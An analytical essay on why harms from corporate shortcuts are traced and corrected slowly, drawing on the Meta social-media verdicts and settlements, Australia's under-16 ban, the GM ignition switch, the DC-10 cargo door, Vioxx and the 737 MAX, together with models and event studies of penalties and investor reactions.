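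In 2023, a US National Academies of Sciences committee concluded that the research did not show that social media causes population-level changes in adolescents' health. Given the evidence since then, it seems more likely than not that social media slightly worsens the average adolescent's mental health and considerably harms some adolescents. It is still unknown whether social media caused most of the rise in depression.

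### Why a jury could decide

In March 2026, two juries ruled against Meta while researchers still disagreed about whether social media harms adolescents. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, and held Meta responsible for 70% of it and YouTube for the rest. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million.

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether social media had harmed one user, KGM, while researchers disagree about its effect on adolescents in general. Epidemiologists can estimate the fraction of cases among users that would not have happened without a product, using the formula (R − 1) / R, where R is the relative risk. With a relative risk of 1.09, the fraction is about 8%. It exceeds one half only when the relative risk is more than 2. If the jurors had known only that KGM used social media and became depressed, they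 would have had little reason to blame the apps.

But the jurors heard weeks of evidence about KGM's use of the apps and the rest of her life. She had started using Instagram at nine, and she might well have belonged to a minority for whom the risk was far above average. The legal test was also easier to meet than a scientific one. A "substantial factor" can be one cause among several, a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, and in California only nine of 12 jurors have to agree. So the jurors could reasonably have been right about KGM even if the average effect on adolescents is tiny, which makes their verdict weak evidence about adolescents in general.

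The New Mexico jury found that Meta had engaged in unfair, deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, and it imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The penalty did not depend on tracing any particular child's illness to Meta. Showing that a company misled people about a risk is generally easier than showing whom the risk harmed. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that in October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay far more, $25 billion, in a separate case about its statements on data privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

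### Rulings and settlements since March

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the trial judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn KGM's verdict in June. Meta appealed in July. In August, Bryan Biedscheid, the judge in the New Mexico child safety case, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook’s Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported that $420 million of this was for treating young people. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

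Biedscheid also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and to silence notifications overnight and during school. Meta objected that the state had ignored the effect of other apps on the same children, according to CNA's *Explainer-How could New Mexico's $567 million ruling change Meta?* The judge partly accepted that kind of argument on age checks, which he thought it would be "inequitable and unduly injurious" to require of Meta but not its competitors.

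He also refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, repeatedly citing the First Amendment and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Those features were central to the state's claim that the apps were addictive, so the ruling left much of the alleged shortcut in place.

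Meta's settlement with the states later that month goes a little further. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalised recommendations, and parents can require either setting. But autoplay and personalised recommendations stay on by default, and Volichenko's team had warned that few teenagers switch on such protections themselves. The daily time limit and overnight block, neither of which covers direct messages, are likely to matter more because they apply automatically and a teenager needs a parent's permission to remove them.

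The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion over ten years, while Meta puts the total at about $18 billion. The trade publication PPC Land added up the payments in the settlement's exhibits and got a guaranteed $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion. Most of the difference between the guaranteed and maximum amounts depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Meta (2026) argued in its announcement that when teenagers face restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another". The argument serves Meta's interests, but it is plausible.

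A second Los Angeles trial would have tested the claims of two more teenagers. TikTok and YouTube settled first, then Meta, and then Snap on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling early spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. The first school district due for trial also settled with all the companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

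### Age limits

Without waiting for the courts, Australia has since 10 December 2025 required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Within days, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?*. But one child can have several accounts, and the effect on children's behaviour was much smaller.

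Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months of the ban. Overall use, which includes children without their own accounts, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that roughly half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had never asked for proof of their age. Daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more parents were unaware that their children had been on social media.

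Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months into the country's ban, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among those aged 12 and 13.

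These studies measured whether children stopped using social media, not their mental health. Use changed so little that any early effect on mental health would be almost impossible to detect. If 4.4% of children stopped, and each improved by the 0.25 standard deviations that May and colleagues estimated, the average across all children would improve by only 0.011 standard deviations. To distinguish that from chance at z = 3, researchers would need to compare about 150,000 children subject to the age limit with as many who were not. Australia's limit could therefore have helped the children who stopped even if the national figures showed no improvement.

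Other governments have followed without waiting for better results. Seven countries now have restrictions in force, according to Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026). Brazil began requiring parental consent for children under 16 in March 2026, and Indonesia introduced restrictions the same month. But France's top court blocked a ban for children under 15.

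None of these governments had proof that social media had caused the rise in adolescent depression, or that an age limit would reduce it. Australia's law grew out of a plan by Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife had urged him to act after reading Haidt's book. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that he argued companies were shaping children's lives for profit and that most parents would support him. In the spring of 2026, Pew found that 82% of Australian adults supported restricting children's access. Voters can want a restriction for reasons largely unrelated to depression, such as bullying and sexual exploitation, where the harm to a particular child is often much easier to trace.

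Acting without proof can be reasonable. In 2024, US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for warning labels on social media, arguing that in an emergency nobody can wait for perfect information. Proof may never come if every child is already using the product. But age limits have drawbacks. Some teenagers may lose touch with friends, everyone may have to give identity documents to more companies, and children who get around the rules may end up on less moderated platforms. If most children evade an age limit, it still has some of these drawbacks but not much of the benefit.

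In September 2026, Australia's parliament passed tougher enforcement laws, and the government has doubled the maximum fine. The eSafety study will follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years. If enforcement improves enough for whole groups of friends to leave social media together, the study could begin to test Haidt's claim about peer groups, though it would still lack a comparable group of Australian children not covered by the law.

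## Was the delay in seeing the harm or in acting on it?

Governments have begun to restrict teenagers' use of social media without proof that it caused their depression, whereas the FAA left the 737 MAX in service after it had worked out what was wrong. These cases are a problem for the thesis that shortcuts last longer when their harm is hard to trace. Perhaps people usually notice a harm early enough but are slow to act on it.

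Two older cases are a demanding test because the harm in both was sudden. General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and took about a decade to recall them. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a 1970s airliner, had a cargo door that could burst open in flight. One did in 1972, and everyone on board survived. Nobody forced the company to fix the door until another one opened and 346 people died.

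### Five timelines

In the table below, attribution counts as accepted once the firm or its regulator had concluded that the product caused the harm. In the last two rows, the count starts at the first signal outside the firm.

| | 737 MAX | Vioxx | Social media | DC-10 cargo door | GM ignition switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2017 | May 1999 | 2006 | August 1971 | 2004 |
| First signal inside the firm | 2012 | March 2000 | 2020 or earlier | 1970 | 2001 |
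| First signal outside the firm | October 2018 | November 2000 | About 2019 | June 1972 | April 2007 |
| Accepted attribution | November 2018 | September 2004 | None | July 1972 | January 2014 |
| Correction | March 2019 | September 2004 | Incomplete | March 1974 | February 2014 |
| Time-to-signal | 17 months | 18 months | About 13 years | 10 months | 2 to 3 years |
| Response time | 4½ months | 3 years 10 months | 7 years so far | 21 months | 6 years 10 months |

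Several of these dates are open to argument. Merck had the result of its VIGOR trial eight months before the journal article appeared. Counting from then, the time-to-signal for Vioxx was ten months and the response took four and a half years. For GM, the table starts with the Chevrolet Cobalt and treats a report linking the switch to the airbags as the signal. But an earlier GM car, the Saturn Ion, had the same problem, and Cobalts stalled from the start. If stalling in traffic counts as the signal, the time-to-signal was close to zero and the response took more than nine years.

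The social media dates are the least certain. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in 2006, but Instagram launched only in 2010, and the features that people now complain about arrived later still. The 2019 signal is the experiment in which Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid people to leave Facebook. Someone could have found a signal much earlier, because the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges relied on student surveys from the 2000s. Nobody used the surveys that way until about a decade later.

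Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and GM all had a warning before they delivered anything to a customer, and a Merck executive had foreseen the blood clots two years before Vioxx went on sale. But we can't infer from these five cases how often companies fail to act on early warnings, because the cases are famous for having gone badly. Engineers find faults in almost every product before its release and correct most of them, and few people write about the faults they corrected.

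In three of the five cases, the response took longer than the wait for a signal. This favours the rival explanation, though less than it might seem to, because the response time includes the time people spent arguing about the cause. Merck defended Vioxx for years, then withdrew it within days of the result that settled the argument. GM announced its recall within weeks of accepting the cause. The DC-10 was the only case in which nearly all the delay came after everybody knew what had happened.

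### A crash that looked like driver error

The GM switch turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy bunch of keys could move it from Run to Accessory while the car was moving, which stopped the engine, cut the power to the steering and brakes, and prevented the airbags from inflating.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, summarised his findings for the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). A single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. Other engineers knew that cars were stalling but did not consider this a safety problem. Valukas found it amazing that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key was in Accessory.

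GM's committees classed the fault as an inconvenience, then debated whether a repair was worth the money. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2014) lists an internal inquiry that GM closed because no solution offered an "acceptable business case". In February 2005, GM warned its dealers but not its customers, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). The notice suggested that drivers take unnecessary items off their key chains. Just Auto reported that GM then approved a redesign of the switch but cancelled it, and that GM's later chronology of events did not explain why.

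The February notice had warned of a possible "stall". GM left that word out of a later bulletin to dealers because it was a "hot" word that could suggest a more serious safety issue, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Whatever the engineers believed, somebody at GM evidently understood how a regulator might interpret a stall.

In July 2005, a 16-year-old died in Maryland when her Cobalt crashed and the airbags did not inflate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, sent investigators and in March 2007 told GM what they had found, according to a chronology by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Two teenage girls had died in another Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. Keith Young, the state trooper who examined the wreck, found that the ignition switch was in the Accessory position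 and the airbags had not inflated. He looked up earlier complaints about Cobalts and linked the switch position to the airbag failure. Researchers at Indiana University, who studied the crash for NHTSA, made the same link in an April 2007 report.

A police officer had solved the problem less than three years after the Cobalt went on sale. GM's engineers did not accept his answer until January 2014, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

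NHTSA did no better. Its staff proposed an investigation in 2007, but the agency turned it down because the cars did not stand out from comparable models in complaints or reported defects, according to HeraldNet's *House panel*. Background rates help explain this. In an invented example, a million small cars have 100 fatal crashes a year and a defect adds 12. The relative risk is only 1.12, and the excess would take about six years to stand out by three standard deviations. But if only four of the 100 ordinary crashes are frontal collisions in which the airbags fail, and all 12 extra crashes are of that kind, the excess would be unmistakable within a year. NHTSA needed to count frontal crashes in which the airbags failed, but its investigators did not understand how the Cobalt's airbags worked.

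The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) faults the agency for missing a defect that it had ample information to identify by 2007. In an account published by the Department of Transportation, the agency said it had examined the available information several times. Both accounts can be true, because investigators who misunderstood how the airbags worked could review the same information repeatedly and still miss the defect.

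Comparing older and newer Cobalts gave GM a better way to find the cause, but one of its own engineers made the comparison misleading. In 2006, Ray DeGiorgio, who had approved the original switch, authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number. Cobalts from the 2008 model year onwards then had a markedly different accident record from earlier ones, although the cars were otherwise similar. Investigators could not explain the difference because they saw the same part number and thought the switch had not changed. When they asked DeGiorgio from 2009 onwards, he told them it had not. Fortune (2014) reported that he later testified that he did not remember authorising the change.

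By 2011, GM's staff knew that airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be to blame. The company's outside lawyers warned that a court might impose punitive damages for the delay. The investigation still made little progress until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them. GM then took another ten months to announce a recall. In a presentation, it estimated that recalling the first 778,563 vehicles would cost $41.3 million, or about $53 each.

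GM paid for Valukas's investigation. In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety complained that he had interviewed nobody about GM's choice of the weaker switch in 2001. It also argued that he had let GM treat the fault as an airbag defect, even though stalling alone had led to more than 300 safety recalls. If GM should have treated a stall as dangerous in itself, it did not need to explain the airbag defect before acting.

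### How many people did the switch kill?

At first, GM linked 13 deaths to the switch. A compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg later received 4,343 claims, accepted those for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). The fund rejected another 349 death claims.

The figure of 124 is the number of accepted claims, and the true toll could be higher or lower. Feinberg's team did no technical evaluations and ignored any driver negligence, Autoblog (2015) reported. Some of the dead might have died even with working airbags. But some families may never have applied, or may have lost the evidence they needed when they scrapped the car.

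In 74% of the deaths that the fund accepted, the driver or passengers were partly responsible, for example because they were drunk, speeding or not wearing a seat belt, according to CNNMoney (2015). This largely explains why people missed the defect. General Motors' recall presentation, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), noted that cars had often left the road or hit something small shortly before the main impact. A driver could make an ordinary mistake, and the switch could then make a survivable crash fatal. If the driver had been speeding, the police would have an obvious explanation for the crash and little reason to check the ignition.

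A car crash is about as sudden as harm can be, yet tracing the crashes to their underlying cause took years because each already had a plausible explanation. The same thing happened with heart attacks in Vioxx patients who had high blood pressure. How quickly people trace a harm therefore depends less on how sudden it is than on whether it already has a familiar explanation. Plane crashes are unusual because there are few enough for investigators to examine each in detail, which NHTSA cannot do for every fatal car crash.

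The GM case is good evidence about attribution but poor evidence about competition, since there is little sign that a race with a rival caused the delay. Small cars compete on price, which probably made managers careful about small costs, but the records of the switch describe ordinary cost control, slow committees and one engineer's decisions. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. That is true only in the sense that the employees who weighed the cost did not believe safety was at stake.

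### The cargo door that opened over Windsor

McDonnell Douglas was racing Lockheed when it developed the DC-10. Lockheed's L-1011 was a very similar three-engined wide-body airliner, Boeing was already selling the 747, and many people in the industry believed that the market could not support all three. The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* concludes that McDonnell Douglas was in a hurry to beat Lockheed, and that without the race its engineers might have paid more attention to the door.

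The rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against it in flight. An electric motor drove hooks around fixed rollers to hold it shut, and pins slid in behind the hooks to lock them. The designers intended a small vent door to close only after that. If the vent door stayed open, the aircraft could not build up a dangerous pressure. But when the hooks stopped short, a baggage handler could push hard enough on the outside handle to bend the mechanism. The vent door then closed and the warning light in the cockpit went out, although the pins were not in place.

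Losing the door would have been serious enough on its own. But when the cargo hold lost pressure, the air in the cabin pressed down on the floor until part of it collapsed. This made the failure worse because the cables that controlled the tail ran through the floor beams.

Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo hatch blew off a DC-10 during certification tests in 1970, and that the FAA ordered McDonnell Douglas to correct the problem. The aircraft entered service in August 1971. By May 1972, three airlines had reported that the electric latches were failing. McDonnell Douglas recommended heavier wiring, but installing it was optional for the airlines.

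Two weeks later, on 12 June, American Airlines flight 96 left Detroit with 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes how the agent who loaded the hold had forced the handle shut with his knee. At 11,750 feet, over Windsor, Ontario, the door tore away and part of the floor fell in. The rudder jammed and the pilots lost control of the tail engine. They steered partly by varying the thrust of the other two engines and landed, with 11 people slightly hurt. The cabin was mostly empty, so the floor was carrying less weight.

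The NTSB had almost fully established the cause within a month of the accident. The near miss had left it with very good evidence, including the aircraft, the door, the crew and the man who had closed the door. On 23 June, 11 days after the accident, its members adopted recommendations to redesign the lock so that nobody could close the handle unless the pins were in place, and to put vents in the cabin floor so that the floor would survive if a door opened anyway.

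### An agreement in place of an order

The FAA enforces repairs through airworthiness directives, which are public and have the force of law. Its staff drafted one after Windsor. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) reports that the FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, then agreed with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division to let the company deal with the door. Instead of a directive, airlines received service bulletins, which they did not have to follow. The bulletins also fell short of what the NTSB had asked for.

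McDonnell Douglas never officially explained why it opposed a directive. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* suggested that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. *DC-10 Case* argues that a directive would have helped Lockheed by drawing attention to the problem, and that the FAA then had a duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has produced a document like Boeing's minutes about MCAS. It is still stronger than the evidence that the race caused the faulty design, because the bulletins and the directive differed mainly in how binding and how public they were.

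A different kind of competition, over who would pay for changes, kept a second warning from being passed on. Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that made the doors, warned in a strongly worded memo that the proposed repairs were inadequate. Convair's managers did not pass it on. Their contract required them to raise objections to the design before production or risk paying for changes themselves, and the bill would have been large.

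In October 1973, McDonnell Douglas issued another optional bulletin, this one for a better lock that would have met the NTSB's first recommendation. On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London, unusually full because of a strike at British Airways. Its door opened at about 11,000 feet. The floor was carrying a heavier load than at Windsor, so it collapsed further and severed the control cables, and the aircraft crashed in a forest 77 seconds later.

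On 6 March, three days after the crash, the FAA issued its first directive on the cargo door, which made bulletins from the summer of 1972 compulsory. In its *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the NTSB said that the directive would substantially reduce the risk but did not meet the board's original recommendation. The FAA made the better lock compulsory later in March, and in 1975 it ordered changes to the floors of all wide-body airliners.

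The FAA is not sure that a directive in 1972 would have saved the 346 people. A metal support plate that would have stopped handlers from forcing the handle was missing from the Turkish aircraft, although McDonnell Douglas's records showed that workers had fitted it. Time reported that three inspectors had signed for the work. A directive might have led to the same false record. That doubt is reasonable if the directive had merely copied the bulletins, although airlines and inspectors might have taken it more seriously. The doubt is weaker if the directive had ordered the NTSB's recommendations, because vents in the floor would have given the aircraft a good chance of surviving even when the door failed.

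### How much of the delay was unavoidable?

We can separate the two explanations by asking how long someone who wanted the answer would have needed to get it. For the DC-10, it took about a month. For the GM switch, it would have taken as long as a mechanic needs to open two switches, once someone suspected them, and Trooper Young suspected them within months of the Wisconsin crash. Nearly all of GM's delay after 2007 was therefore avoidable.

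Merck could have avoided only part of the delay, because even with the best intentions it could not have got a firm answer in a month. VIGOR had taken little more than a year, so a placebo-controlled trial that began in late 2000 might have finished in 2002, about two years before the withdrawal. Pooling its existing trials would have given Merck much of the answer sooner.

Meta could have tested individual features within a year or so. But even a willing investigator would need years and the cooperation of entire schools or towns to measure any slow harm to whole groups of friends, so some of that delay comes from the difficulty of detecting such harm.

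These rough estimates suggest that the detectability of harm sets the shortest possible delay. It is a poor guide to the actual delay, which depends on whether anybody with power wants an answer. The two also interact, because harm that is harder to detect is easier to dispute. McDonnell Douglas could not deny that its door had come off, so it could only argue about how to fix it. Merck could say in good faith that the cause was still open, and did so for four years.

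### What happens to drugs in general

Drugs are the one field where researchers have measured these delays across hundreds of products. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs withdrawn anywhere in the world between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. For a quarter of the drugs it was a year or less, and for another quarter it was 15 years or more. The interval did not consistently shorten over those six decades, although drug monitoring improved a great deal.

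That would make the delay for Vioxx somewhat shorter than usual. The comparison is loose, because a first report is often a single doctor's letter about a single patient, which is weaker evidence than a signal as defined here. The typical delay would be shorter than six years if it were measured from when the evidence justified an investigation. The sample also includes only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out any dangerous drug still on sale.

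Downing and colleagues avoided that problem in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017) by starting from approvals instead. They followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments for a median of nearly 12 years. About a third (71) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind, or a safety announcement from the FDA. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

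Since an event in this study is something the FDA or the company did, those 4.2 years include both the wait for a signal and at least part of the response. Subtracting one study's median from the other's wouldn't show which was longer, because the studies cover different drugs and measure from different starting points. The second study does show that the response was seldom drastic. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were warnings and announcements, which, like the new label on Vioxx, may not have changed much.

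Haste may also have played a part. Safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its own deadline, and among those it had approved early, based on preliminary evidence of benefit. But speed alone does not explain the pattern, because safety events were less common among drugs with the very shortest reviews, which may have been easier to judge.

### Other causes of delay

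Weak legal powers account for some of the delay. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA could not order a company to rewrite the label of a drug already on sale. It had to negotiate, which helps explain why changing the Vioxx label took 22 months. Legal limits also narrowed what the New Mexico judge would order Meta to change. Yet the FAA had all the power it needed in 1972 and had already drafted a directive, and NHTSA could have opened an investigation in 2007. Legal power seems necessary for a quick correction, but it clearly isn't enough.

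Regulators also depended on information that the firms held. Boeing had the simulator result, Merck had the unpublished trials, and Meta could run experiments that no university could match. This dependence makes concealment effective, and concealment can take very little effort. DeGiorgio misled GM's own investigators for years by leaving a part number unchanged, and the false entry in the Turkish aircraft's records hid the missing plate from everyone who might have fitted one. Concealment also explains much of what happened at GM better than diffuse harm does. But it would have been far less effective if the crashes had seemed unexplained, because more people would have looked for a cause.

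A product's benefits are a more defensible reason for delay. Vioxx relieved pain and was easier on the stomach, and social media lets teenagers talk to their friends, which they value. Regulators who act on a false alarm take those benefits away for nothing. But this justifies delay only when correcting the harm means losing the product. GM's customers would have lost an afternoon at the dealership, and airlines could modify a cargo door between flights.

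The timing of several corrections matches public attention better than it matches the available evidence. The FAA learned little about the DC-10's door from the Paris crash that it could not have learned from the Windsor incident, and the main difference was that 346 people died in Paris. Critics of the FAA call this "tombstone technology", meaning that safety changes come only after enough people have died. Near misses sometimes bring a quick response, as with the groundings of the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX 9 in 2024. But both groundings followed widely publicised failures, and the second also followed two recent disasters.

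Attention also tends to stay on the product that failed. After Paris, the FAA did not review cargo door designs on other airliners for 15 years. In 1987, a cargo door opened on a Pan Am 747, and the NTSB later criticised Boeing and the FAA for failing to correct the problem in time. In February 1989, a door tore off a United Airlines 747 after it left Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. The FAA began its wider review after that accident.

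## Do buyers, investors and courts punish a harm that appears late?

A firm decides whether to take a shortcut long before anybody is hurt. If the penalty comes late enough, the shortcut can be worth taking even if the penalty is certain, as in the earlier example of a shortcut that saved $10 million a year. This reasoning can be written as a general formula.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a shortcut earns a firm g dollars a year until correction, which comes after T years. There is then a probability p that somebody succeeds in attributing the harm to the firm, which costs it L in damages, fines and lost customers. If the firm discounts future money at a rate r, the shortcut pays when:

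(g/r)(1 − e^(−rT)) > pLe^(−rT)

The left side is the present value of the gains, and the right side is the present value of the expected penalty. The table uses invented figures: a gain of $600 million a year, a penalty of $5 billion and a discount rate of 10%.

| Time to correction | Chance of attribution | Value of gains | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 100% | $0.24 billion | $4.8 billion |
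| 5 months | 20% | $0.24 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 20 years | 100% | $5.2 billion | $0.68 billion |
| 20 years | 20% | $5.2 billion | $0.14 billion |

With these figures, delay matters more than doubt about the cause. A penalty that is certain to come in 20 years still leaves the firm $4.5 billion ahead, while a one-in-five chance of a penalty after five months makes the shortcut unprofitable on average. The shortcut breaks even when the delay is T = (1/r) ln(1 + prL/g), which is about six years if attribution is certain and about 18 months if the chance of attribution is one in five. To deter a shortcut with a 20-year delay and a one-in-five chance of attribution, the penalty would have to be about $190 billion, which very few companies could pay.

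Real penalties often grow with the number of victims, but this may not offset the delay. If every year of sales adds to the eventual damages, then over 20 years each year's addition would have to be more than three times the yearly gain to deter the firm, even if the harm were certain to be traced to it. If the chance of tracing it were one in five, each addition would have to be 16 times the yearly gain.

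Managers may look less far ahead than the firm's owners. With the same invented figures, a penalty that was sure to come after four years would turn the shortcut into a net loss of about $1.4 billion for the firm. But a manager who leaves after three years sees gains worth $1.6 billion and none of the penalty. Owners can counter this by paying her in shares that she must hold for many years. The share price might also fall before she leaves, but only if investors expect the penalty.

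### How investors react

In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the direct cost of the recalls. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) cites their estimate that a firm's value falls by twelve times the direct cost, and treats the excess as lost reputation. Jovanovic estimates that reputation made up about 8% of the value of transport equipment makers between 1978 and 2007. Some economists have argued that falling share prices are enough to deter firms from selling dangerous products, but in his model even a loss of twelve times the direct cost is too small to make firms take enough care, so he proposes adding a tax on recalls. The model assumes that defects become public, so it cannot show what deters a firm whose defect may stay hidden.

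Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, found much weaker punishment. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with its usual return. Of 147 major recalls by American carmakers in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, they studied the 91 that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in advance. Share prices recovered most of their losses in about a week. Investors punished recalls mainly in 1977–78, when the regulator was enforcing the rules vigorously, and mainly at Chrysler, which was already vulnerable. This suggests that investors cared more about what a recall would cost the company than about how dangerous the cars were.

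Bromiley and Marcus also doubted that managers would learn much from average losses, since each manager sees only a few recalls. A financial officer at Ford noticed that the company's shares fell on the day it was acquitted in a trial over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a crash, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss. He concluded that the share price was a poor guide to how the company was doing.

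Air crashes are easier to study because they come as a surprise. In *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues cite a study of 138 disasters involving US airlines between 1962 and 2003. Within one trading day, the airline's shares fell an average of 2.8% and the aircraft maker's 0.8%. In their own study of 610 incidents between 1995 and 2019, share prices became more volatile when more people died, but volatility returned to normal within 60 days.

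*Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015) found that a manufacturer's shares typically fell by about 0.5% after one of its aircraft crashed. The fall was statistically significant only when the manufacturer might have been at fault. In those cases the shares kept drifting down for weeks, while in the others they recovered. Investors therefore seem to care whether the manufacturer is to blame, and they often decide before the cause is clear.

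Rivals do not reliably gain from a competitor's disaster. Jarrell and Peltzman found that when one carmaker issued a recall, competing carmakers also lost value. Rival airlines' shares tend to rise after a crash that kills few people but fall after a major disaster, perhaps because passengers become nervous about flying in general. Aircraft makers may benefit more from a rival's safety problems. After eight incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal, Boeing's shares fell while those of Airbus and Embraer, a smaller Brazilian manufacturer, rose.

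Event studies are less suited to harms that emerge slowly. If investors see a 50% chance of a $10 billion liability, the shares should already be worth $5 billion less, and confirmation will lower their value by only the other $5 billion. The fall in Meta's shares after the Los Angeles verdict may understate investors' total losses for this reason.

### What Boeing and Merck paid

Boeing lost 11% of its market value, almost $27 billion, in the two trading days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash (Katz, Jasper and Johnsson, 2019, *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade*). Even then, its shares were worth more than they had been before the Lion Air crash. Like the FAA, investors had apparently decided that Boeing could deal with the problem while the aircraft kept flying.

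Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value, about $27 billion, on the day it withdrew Vioxx. That was more than ten years' sales of the drug, so investors probably expected large legal costs as well as lost revenue.

In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over heart attacks and strokes. In 2011, it agreed to pay another $950 million to end a federal investigation into how it had promoted the drug. Shareholders who accused the company of misleading them about the risk got an $830 million settlement in 2016, nearly 16 years after VIGOR.

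Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year, or roughly $11 billion between the VIGOR results and the withdrawal. It is possible that Merck profited from the delay despite the punishment, which would make the punishment a poor deterrent to other companies. Whether it did cannot be determined from these figures, because revenue is not profit, Merck also had large legal fees, and it would have kept some of the sales if it had clearly warned patients.

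Boeing was punished sooner. In January 2021, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid trial on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Only about a tenth of this was a fine. Airlines received $1.77 billion in compensation, and $500 million went to the families of those who died.

The grounding cost Boeing far more, because airlines pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery. Boeing delivered 380 airliners in 2019, less than half its 2018 total, while Airbus delivered 863. Boeing began losing this money without anyone having to prove in court how much harm it had done. Most of the punishment followed from the regulators' orders, and Boeing would have escaped much of it if regulators had let the MAX fly while the company fixed the software.

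### Why airlines kept buying the MAX

Airlines know far more about aircraft than most buyers know about the products they use, and by the spring of 2019 they all knew that the MAX had a dangerous fault. But few could easily leave Boeing. Airbus was the only other company making large numbers of comparable aircraft, and at the end of 2019 it had unfilled orders for more than 7,000 aircraft, over eight years' production at that year's rate. An airline that cancelled its MAX orders would have joined the back of that queue. It might also have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics and buy a new stock of spare parts.

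The long queue also limited what Airbus could gain, because it could not quickly build aircraft for Boeing's unhappy customers. Some airlines used Boeing's difficulties to bargain instead. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them at a substantial discount from the list price. Large buyers usually get discounts, so this one may not have punished Boeing much. Passengers had even less power, because they usually choose a flight by its price and departure time and may not know which aircraft they will board.

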